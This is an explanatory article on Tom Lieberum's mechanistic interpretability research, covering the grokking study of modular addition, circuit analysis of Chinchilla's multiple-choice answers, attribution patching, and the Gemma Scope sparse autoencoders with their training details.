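# Tom Lieberum on scaling circuit analysis and open sparse autoencoders

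## Lieberum's early work and the network that learned modular addition

Tom Lieberum is a research engineer at Google DeepMind who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. As an independent researcher, he contributed to a study, published in 2022 and 2023, of a small network that learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock. At DeepMind, he led a 2023 study of how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. He was also first author of Gemma Scope (2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into more readable parts. In 2025, his team reported tests that led it to work less on sparse autoencoders. Nearly all of this is joint work, and Lieberum has published few opinions of his own,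 so it is important to distinguish his views from those in his papers and those of his team.

In an early 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who led the study of the small network and later joined the same DeepMind team, compared the field's aim to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. Training produces a large set of numbers that does a task well, and the researcher wants to know what algorithm those numbers carry out.

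### How a transformer computes

The small network and the large language models in Lieberum's later work are all transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) using a learned lookup table, the embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. This starts the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position. Every later layer reads from the sum and adds its output to it.

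Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much the head copies from each position. The head uses them to average the values, which contain the information it copies, and writes the result into the residual stream.

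The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It feeds the position's vector into a layer of neurons, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a weighted sum of their outputs back into the stream. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

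A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that produces a particular behaviour. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activation space; "this word is a noun" might be one. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. The overlap causes interference, but if most features are absent most of the time, the interference is rare enough for the network to tolerate.

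In forum comments, Lieberum argued that many features are sparse by nature, since a word belongs to only one language and an image can hold only so many objects, so a network under pressure to use fewer parameters might use superposition. Asked whether anyone had seen this in practice, he said he knew of no work identifying it in quite that form in practical networks, but he pointed to toy models and an indirect result from Anthropic. An activation function that works against superposition had ruined a language model's performance, and adding a normalisation step, which makes superposition possible again, had restored it. He acknowledged that something else could explain the recovery.

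### The posts he wrote alone

Lieberum's first listed post, from August 2021, asked other readers, "How should my timelines influence my career choice?" Timelines are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In December 2021 he posted "Understanding the tensor product formulation in Transformer Circuits", about a notation for describing what a transformer does.

In a longer solo post from June 2022, Lieberum considered how to measure how much one attention head feeds another. The earlier head writes to the residual stream through a matrix A, and the later head reads from it through a matrix B. Lieberum first scored the pair by the share of A's output directions that B does not send to zero. He rejected this score because trained matrices almost never send a direction exactly to zero, so practically every pair would get the maximum. His second approach broke each matrix into the directions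 it reads, the directions it writes and how strongly it amplifies each. On this view, two heads compose strongly when B responds most to the directions that A amplifies most.

Anthropic had already proposed a score of this kind, the size of the product BA divided by the sizes of B and A. Lieberum preferred a version with a tighter denominator, which he credited to Nick Turner and Jack Strand. This version reaches its maximum when the two matrices have the same directions in the same order of importance. He could not show that the maximum occurs only in this case, and asked readers for help.

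### A network that generalised late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero on reaching 113. The input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer as 113 logits at the equals sign. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

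The network soon memorised the training pairs, getting every one right while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Training continued, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

A first account of how the network works appeared in August 2022 as a post by Nanda and Lieberum, though it is written in Nanda's first person throughout. The 2023 paper has five authors, with Lieberum third. Its statement of contributions credits Nanda with reverse-engineering the weights, assembling the main evidence and finding the two main progress measures. Early in the project, Lieberum created a minimal setup that grokked modular addition, a one-layer transformer without the usual normalisation step, and found what the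 statement calls "the surprising periodicity within the model's internals". As a or b runs from 0 to 112, the network's activations rise and fall in regular waves. That observation became the first of the paper's four lines of evidence, and Nanda worked out what the waves were for.

### The algorithm

Waves suit modular addition because they repeat. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Then cos(wx) takes the same value at x and at x + 113, so adding a multiple of 113 to an input doesn't change the result of a calculation that uses only such waves. Geometrically, the network puts the number a at the angle wa on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles.

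The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This step is easy, since a lookup table can hold any function of a single number. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the four quantities according to two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here lies the difficulty, because the network must multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and a plain weighted sum cannot do that. According to Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads help by using attention weights that are themselves waves in a and b, so that weight times value gives a product of waves. The other two heads mostly amplify the embedding. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices then compute

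cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so a weighted sum is enough. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113.

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. With k = 14, each number is multiplied by 14 to give its position in steps of 1/113 of a turn. The number 50 is at 14 × 50 = 700 steps, which is six full turns and 22 steps. The number 80 is at 103 steps after removing full turns. Together they make 125 steps, or one full turn and 12 steps. The candidate 17 is at 14 × 17 = 238 steps, which is two full turns and 12 steps. The angles match, so the cosine of their difference is 1.

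A single frequency can barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the wrong candidate c = 25 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, c = 17, because the eight places between them make almost exactly one turn of the circle. With k = 35, the same wrong candidate scores −0.990. The network therefore adds up waves of several frequencies. The network that the researchers studied most closely used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the total would be 5 at c = 17 and about 1.4 at c = 25. Networks that started from other random weights used other frequencies, usually three or four of them.

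### Evidence from ablation

Nanda and colleagues found that a formula in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. They also found that the output matrices read from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. A formula that fits a network's activations might still describe something the network does not use, so they changed the network to match their account and measured how the loss changed.

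| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions this one does worse than guessing. The improvements in the middle rows are large as percentages (the loss falls by 50% and 70%), but the loss was already tiny. They do fit the idea that whatever lies outside the key frequencies is leftover noise. The account is also incomplete, since 79 neurons fall short of the 85% mark and a sum of the five cosines explains only 95% of the variance in the logits.

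### Watching the circuit form

Because the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could look for its beginnings earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the visible behaviour changes all at once. For the restricted loss, they broke the logits into waves, kept only the constant term and the terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, and computed the loss of what was left. This loss is low when the circuit alone can do the task. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs. This loss is low when the network can answer those pairs from memory.

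For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, and the restricted loss stays high. In this phase, memorisation, the network does not use the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss and test loss both stay flat, but the excluded loss climbs throughout and the restricted loss begins to fall. The rise in excluded loss means that the network has come to rely on the key frequencies even for pairs it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation. In the third phase, cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss suddenly drops and the network's weights shrink sharply.

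They attribute the late jump in test accuracy to weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero throughout training. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised answers need. Once the circuit is complete, weight decay removes the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises sharply. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks never grokked. Networks trained on 60% of the pairs or more generalised at once, while those trained on 20% or less had not done so after 40,000 epochs.

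Vikrant Varma and colleagues later developed the idea into a theory in which two circuits compete on efficiency. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the theory predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised loses that ability, and in "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only in part.

### Disputes over the algorithm

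The account of the algorithm has held up less well than the account of training. Nanda and colleagues had checked other primes, two-layer networks and different amounts of data, and found some version of the same algorithm in every network that generalised under weight decay, but they had not varied the attention mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) did so in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using addition modulo 59. With standard attention they found the algorithm described above, which they named the Clock. When they held the attention weights constant, the network instead averaged the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle, and computed which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contained that midpoint.

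The Pizza algorithm produces a weak signal when a and b sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint then lies near the centre and an extra factor in the logits, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, approaches zero. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Many of their networks fitted neither description, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings.

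Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the Clock interpretation more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's group had released, they examined the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency together. If attention multiplied the waves, the Clock network's points should have lain on a circle. Instead, they lay on a filled disc, as in the Pizza network, which is the shape produced by adding the two embedded points. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

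If they are right, the 2023 paper misplaced a step, and most of the multiplication would happen in the MLP neurons instead of the attention heads. The paper would still be right about the circular embedding and the cosines of a + b that Nanda's group measured after the neurons. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a common template for both algorithms. In this template, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the answer is the one number that several such sets share. They also record a failed attempt to generalise the 2023 algorithm. Other researchers had extended it from modular addition to other mathematical groups, but a further team found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on permutations.

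Even the claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the network may have been too strong. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work identified what single neurons do without fully explaining how they combine into a solution. In the two-layer networks it studies, which have no attention, each neuron gives a noisy signal. The neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel as in a majority vote. Each neuron ends up with the frequency that happens to be strongest and best aligned in the random initial weights, because that frequency outgrows the others. The paper's account of grokking also has three stages, memorisation and then two stages of generalisation, with weight decay again doing the pruning.

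### Whether the method scales

Further study of modular addition would not show whether the same approach works on a language model. The task was unusually favourable because it has an exact answer, a single circuit solves it, and the researchers could describe what they found with the existing mathematics of waves. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. The measures also depend on knowing the finished circuit, and could not predict when the jump would come. Nanda and colleagues left open whether interpretability would scale to large models, and whether all of a large model's sophisticated behaviour has an explanation that people could understand.

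Nanda took the same view when the host of AXRP asked how far findings from small models carry over. He called it an empirical question with little data on it. His best example was the induction head, a simple circuit for continuing repeated text, which he and his colleagues had first found in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still named grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Chinchilla, the model in Lieberum's 2023 study, is more than five times the size of the largest model in Nanda's example.

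## How Chinchilla picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They wanted to address two weaknesses of earlier work. Researchers had studied circuits only in small models, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Earlier studies had also usually identified which components mattered and how information flowed between them, but not what the information was, so researchers could not predict what a circuit would do on unfamiliar inputs. Lieberum's colleague Vladimir Mikulik proposed the project, and Lieberum ran most of the experiments.

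### Why multiple choice

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. Each prompt listed four options labelled A to D and ended with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a single letter. The model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. The paper deals only with the second step, which is closer to an algorithm.

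That step seemed to appear only in the largest of three Chinchilla models. The researchers scored each model once on the letter it chose and once on the text of the options:

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model beats that when scored on the text of the answers but barely does when scored on the letter, which suggests that it has some of the knowledge but cannot turn it into a letter. A synthetic test supported this reading. The models had to pick the option that matched a given fragment of a word, which required no knowledge, and again only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones split their probability evenly among the four letters.

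Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network. A later result supports this. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave similarly simple questions to a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters, and it got them all right.

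### The components that write the answer

The search began with direct logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. Chinchilla divides the final vector by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of its size, before applying the unembedding matrix W. If the RMS is held fixed, the output f of each component makes its own separate contribution:

contribution to the logits = W f / RMS

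A component that raises the logits for all four letters equally doesn't help the model choose between them. The researchers therefore calculated each component's net effect, which is its effect on the right letter's logit minus its average effect on the logits for A, B, C and D. Suppose B is right, and a head adds 1.4 to the logit for B and 0.2 to each of the others. The average is 0.5, so the head's net effect is 0.9. This measure misses components that help the model to answer with a letter at all, and the researchers had found several of those.

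Lieberum and his colleagues averaged the net effects over 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well. Out of 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive effect.

A component with a large direct effect may have little total effect, because later layers can cancel it. To check, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a component's output with its output on a second prompt that had a different right answer, and measured the change in the logit of the second prompt's answer. This gives the component's total effect, including its effect through later layers. When they patched all 45 components together, the model recovered most of its usual accuracy on the second prompt's answer while reading the first prompt.

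### From the text of an option to its letter

A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The researchers multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector there, since a head copies almost nothing from a position whose value is close to zero. The 32 heads fell roughly into four groups, with blurred boundaries:

- Correct letter heads attend from the final token to the label of the right option, whichever letter that is.
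- Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter.
- Uniform heads spread their attention about evenly over the four labels.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens, and may strengthen information that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLPs were specialised too. They strongly boosted one or two letters when those were correct, but had little effect or did some harm when another letter was correct. Much of Chinchilla's apparently general skill therefore comes from parts that do not follow a general rule. The correct letter heads come closest to following a general rule. Among them is head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), which has the largest direct effect of any component.

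Correct letter heads attend to the labels, not to the text of the options. In a transformer, information moves only forwards through the text, and each label comes before its option. In a question about the capital of France, the B in "(B) Paris" therefore cannot carry information about Paris, so some other part of the network must already have singled out Paris. However, a later label can hold information about earlier options, and the paper mentions one head that may use it.

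To find the missing part, Lieberum and colleagues patched the connections that feed the queries of the correct letter heads. The strongest effect came from L24 H18, a head with a large total effect and a small direct one. It and two other heads, called content gatherers in the paper, attend from the final token to the end of the correct option's text. In the example, they carry information from the end of "Paris" to the final token. That information shapes L40 H62's query so that it matches the key at B, and L40 H62 then raises the logit for B. By that point, a scattered set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, has already written each letter's identity at its label.

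This part of the analysis was preliminary. It left open how the content gatherers' queries form and how the text of an option is summarised at its last token.

### What the queries and keys represent

The paper's second aim was to find out what information the correct letter heads use. From 1,024 prompts, the researchers collected each head's queries at the final token and its keys at the labels. They split each vector into its average over the prompts and a remainder, so that the match between a query q and a key k became a sum of four products:

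q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

Here q̄ and k̄ are the averages, and q′ and k′ are the remainders. Only the last product contained significant information about which letter was right.

The researchers then ran singular value decomposition on the remainders to find the directions along which they varied most. Three directions captured 65–80% of the variance. In L40 H62, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter, and the queries pointed towards the matching corners with more scatter. Four clusters centred on their average need at most three dimensions, so finding three is unsurprising. The more important result is that attention computed from those three directions alone worked as well as attention computed from the full vectors.

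The clusters might stand for "second item in a list" or for "the item labelled B". As long as the second item is always B, no experiment can tell these apart, so the researchers changed the prompts. Changing the separators between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, because they hardly attended to the numbers.

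The heads seem to use both a general feature for position in a list and a feature specific to A, B, C and D. With new labels, the queries and keys kept roughly the same directions but lay closer to the average, which weakens the match between them.

Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the heads' operation as a short program. It gets the item number at each label, gets the number of the correct item from the final token, finds the label where the two match best, and raises the logit of the letter there. They called the names in this program correct only "to a first approximation". The heads' keys differ between B, Y and 2, while a true item number would be the same for all three. The program also cannot predict what the heads would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D. They thought such code may be enough to describe a whole circuit roughly, but that a detailed description probably has to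 use the linear algebra.

### Results that did not fit

The components' total effects were only loosely related to their direct effects, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, though they guessed that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong. They also could not explain why nearly all of the 45 components had a negative total effect when B was the right answer. Total effects varied so much from prompt to prompt that the researchers decided against using them to shorten the list of components.

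One possible cause is backup behaviour, in which other components compensate when an experimenter changes one component. Patching an important component can then make it look unimportant. The evidence also comes from a narrow set of inputs. The researchers found that largely the same components were involved in answering the synthetic questions, but they did not test what these components do in ordinary text.

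The paper concludes that existing techniques give promising results in a very large model, but ones that are "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". It calls for better tools, and for automation because the work took so much manual labour.

In a forum post announcing the paper, Nanda called the project a "many month manual slog". Nanda, who was neither a main contributor nor a main adviser, guessed that circuits are about this messy in models of every size. If so, researchers can study the mess in small models, where experiments run much faster. The paper does not argue for this view.

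A reader of Nanda's post asked whether training the model for longer would make the circuit cleaner. Lieberum had a hunch that some of the heads specialised in one letter were "proto-correct-letter-heads", which further training might turn into general ones. The team had never investigated this, and Lieberum thought it could go either way. Work like the grokking study, in which a tidy circuit replaced memorised answers late in training, supported the idea that the heads would become cleaner. But if the second option is always labelled B, training wouldn't push the model to separate "look for B" from "look for the second choice", so the training data might need random labels. Lieberum added that even with unlimited data, a model has limited capacity and would probably still spread its representations over many components.

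### Faster ways to locate components

Lieberum was the second author of *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which responded to the call for automation. The paper starts from the problem that activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. If each neuron at each token counts as a component, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion of them on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

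Attribution patching, which Nanda had proposed in 2022, replaces all these runs with an estimate. The gradient measures how much the model's loss would change if a component's output changed slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference between two prompts gives

estimated effect = (output on the second prompt − output on the first) · gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. Researchers can then patch only the highest-ranked components to check them.

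The estimate assumes that effects are linear, and Kramár and colleagues found two ways this assumption can hide important components. One occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. Suppose the attention weight is 0.999 and a patched key would lower it to 0.1. At 0.999, the weight barely responds to small changes in the key, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.009, which is a hundred times too small. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the computation.

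The other problem arises when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so that a small error in either one can bring the estimate close to zero. To correct for this, they repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time, and average the absolute values of the results. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat every other shortcut they tried, and the two corrections improved it further. They had to check the estimates against exact patching, which takes a lot of compute, so they could test only a few kinds of prompt.

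Independent comparisons have also favoured the gradient approach. Mueller and colleagues found that a variant that takes the gradient in several steps located circuits best on average, while exact patching took too long on larger models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains from combining methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. These advances speed up only the search for circuits, and explaining what the located components do "still largely requires human analysis", according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

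### Multiple-choice circuits in other models

In 2023, it was an open question whether other models use the same algorithm. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues studied three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and again found that a small share of the attention heads produces the letter. In Olmo 7B, a single head in layer 24 was responsible for encoding the choice. Like Chinchilla's heads, Olmo and the Qwen model treated the usual letters as a special case. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, both models first raised the logits of A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in a late layer.

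Mueller and colleagues tested directly whether a model first computes the position of the answer and then looks up its letter. They took pairs of prompts with different labels and with correct answers in different positions, and transplanted part of the residual stream from one prompt into the other. If that part encodes the answer's position, the model should output the receiving prompt's label for that position. On school science questions, this happened in up to 88% of cases in Gemma 2 2B and 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The method is trained to choose directions that pass this test, so the result shows that a usable code for position exists, though perhaps not the only one. This is still better evidence for an "Nth item" feature than the Chinchilla study provides.

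Two studies from 2026 examined what happens before a model picks the letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Right after the last option, a probe could predict the position of the option the model would choose. When they shuffled the labels, it could still predict the position but not the letter, which became readable only near the end of the prompt. They warn that an analysis of the final token, like most of the Chinchilla study, can miss this earlier decision. However, patching the information the probe read at that earlier point hardly changed the answer, so the model may not use the information in that form.

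Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, asked why a model that would otherwise answer correctly gives a wrong answer after reading a persuasive passage. In four families of open models, they traced the change to a few "decision heads", which copy whichever option they attend to. Because these heads attend to the end of an option's text, Sun and colleagues consider them closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. They also found a single direction in the residual stream that largely governs which option the heads select, making progress on a question the 2023 paper had left open. In one test on Llama 3 8B, where the passage never named the wrong answer it supported, restoring one head's normal output recovered about 67% of the probability that the right answer had lost.

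### Whether size makes circuits harder to find

The Chinchilla study showed that the techniques can be run on a large model, but it could not separate the effect of size from that of design. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, Venkatesh (2026) argues that design matters more. The paper compares Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals caused 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. The tasks were working out who receives something in a sentence with two names, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts that all the models in a family knew.

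| Model | Names | Repetition | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the families is much larger than the gaps within them, although the largest Pythia model needs more removals than the middle one on every task. The removal counts are not fully comparable, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disrupts a group of heads. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for both names and facts is also in the first layer. That head may supply something many tasks need, in which case finding it would explain little about any one of them.

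Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and method, and that only matched models trained with and without shared keys and values could isolate the cause. The largest model in the comparison has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, and none of the tasks is multiple choice.

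## Gemma Scope: how the open sparse autoencoders were built and tested

The Chinchilla paper had called for automation, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to automate one part of the work, finding out what information a model's components use. An SAE rebuilds a model's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise. In July 2024, Lieberum's team released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 language models.

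### Why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's post announcing the release, researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one feature, but in practice neurons are active for many unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, which Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks trained on artificial data.

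In a forum discussion, Lieberum gave an example of how one neuron could carry two unrelated signals. Suppose both signals are small numbers around zero and only one is present at a time. The network could subtract 100 from the first and add 100 to the second. A value of −99.3 would then mean that the first signal is at 0.7, and 100.7 would mean that the second is. Anyone who assumed the neuron measured a single thing would misread it. Lieberum argued that superposition can be a sound way to store information and doesn't necessarily mean the network is disorganized, though he added that a real network might not use it on data like this.

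Researchers can work with superposition because only a few features are present at once. A model may be able to detect millions of features, but in the announcement's example, it probably won't use features related to relativity when writing about omelettes. An SAE is designed to account for each activation with a short list of features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an SAE by an encoder and a decoder:

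f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector from the language model, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The list f(x) has many more entries than x, but nearly all of them are zero. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The paper uses "feature" only for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent, since a latent may not match any of them.

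The function σ decides which latents are active. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training lowers the following loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L0 penalty, is λ times the number of active latents.

Suppose an SAE has two latents, both with a threshold of 0.5, and the encoder's sums are 0.4 and 1.2. JumpReLU turns these into 0 and 1.2. The 0.4 may be only interference from the second feature. If the two latents' directions have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/3, an activation that contains only the second feature, at strength 1.2, also has a component of 0.4 along the first direction. With the first latent off and the biases at zero, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is λ, the penalty for one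 active latent. A plain ReLU would keep both values, which would add a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 and another λ for the extra active latent.

An SAE learns features that researchers haven't specified in advance, so they have to infer afterwards what a latent might mean from the passages in which it is active. One latent described in the announcement is active on idioms, including on the word "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

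### Separating presence from strength

The first SAEs for language models used a plain ReLU with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the latents' activations instead of the number of active latents. This makes the estimated strengths too low. If the true strength is 1.2 and the penalty is 0.4 per unit, the loss for an estimate f is (1.2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.0. A smaller penalty reduces the bias but lets more latents activate weakly when they should be inactive.

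Lieberum's team published two designs in 2024 that address this problem, Gated and JumpReLU. Senthooran Rajamanoharan was first author of both papers, and Lieberum was fourth author of the Gated paper and second author of the JumpReLU paper. The Gated design uses one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their strength, and applies the penalty only to the first. JumpReLU separates the two in a similar way using only a threshold, and its L0 penalty is the same whether f is 1.0 or 1.2. Lieberum and colleagues describe JumpReLU as a slight improvement on the alternatives. It also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, whereas the TopK design keeps a fixed number.

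The jump makes training harder. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes neither the output nor the number of active latents, so the ordinary gradient gives no information about which way to move the threshold. The team therefore estimated a gradient from activations within a small window around the threshold. Too wide a window biases the estimate and worsens the reconstruction, but if the window is too narrow, the estimate is so noisy that the threshold fails to train.

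### The trouble with toy data

An SAE's dictionary is hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In an early experiment, other researchers avoided this problem by making artificial activations out of 512 known features in 256 dimensions. An SAE recovered the features, but the results on a small language model's MLP looked quite different.

Lieberum replied with questions from a discussion in his team. They asked what justified the assumptions behind the artificial data, and suggested examining how real MLP activations are distributed. They also thought that two features per dimension made the problem too easy, because features could mostly form opposite pairs that hardly interfere. Lieberum then partly retracted this last point, because the way the experiment chose its directions ruled out such pairs. In a follow-up giving his own view, he wrote that the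 mismatch was evidence that some assumption failed for real MLPs. He thought a more faithful toy model would let researchers improve the method with confidence.

His team later ran into the same difficulty. In its first progress update, in 2024, the Google DeepMind interpretability team said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. It had tried SAEs on the small network from Anthropic's superposition work, but found the network "too toy" to stand in for a language model. It had also tried compressed versions of transformers built to carry out known programs, and ran into a range of problems. The team was cautious about using language models to interpret latents. Google's Gemini had explained a latent that the researchers thought uninterpretable, but they warned that the approach may introduce systematic biases.

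### What the release contains

Most earlier SAE work on modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the models were private. In every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, Gemma Scope covers the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both.

| Gemma 2 model | Where the SAEs are | Main dictionary sizes |
|---|---|---|
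| 2B | All three sites in all 26 layers | 16,000 and 65,000 latents |
| 9B | All three sites in all 42 layers | 16,000 and 131,000 latents |
| 27B | Residual stream at 3 of 46 layers | 131,000 latents |
| 9B, chat version | Residual stream at 3 of 42 layers | 16,000 and 131,000 latents |

The first two rows alone make 408 combinations of layer, site and size. The team also trained larger dictionaries, with up to about a million latents, at a few layers. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents, though many latents probably overlap. The team trained several versions of each SAE with different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

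Lieberum and colleagues thought this coverage essential for circuit analysis. A dictionary for one layer can show which features are present there, but tracing a circuit means finding which features in earlier layers produced those in later ones. Existing methods for tracing circuits between latents had worked on smaller models, and the team hoped researchers could extend them to models of this size.

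For the same purpose, they included one set of transcoders for the 2B model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so a researcher can replace the whole MLP with it when tracing a circuit. At equal sparsity, the transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP's output did, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 Small. The paper lists several possible reasons, including mistakes in one of the two implementations.

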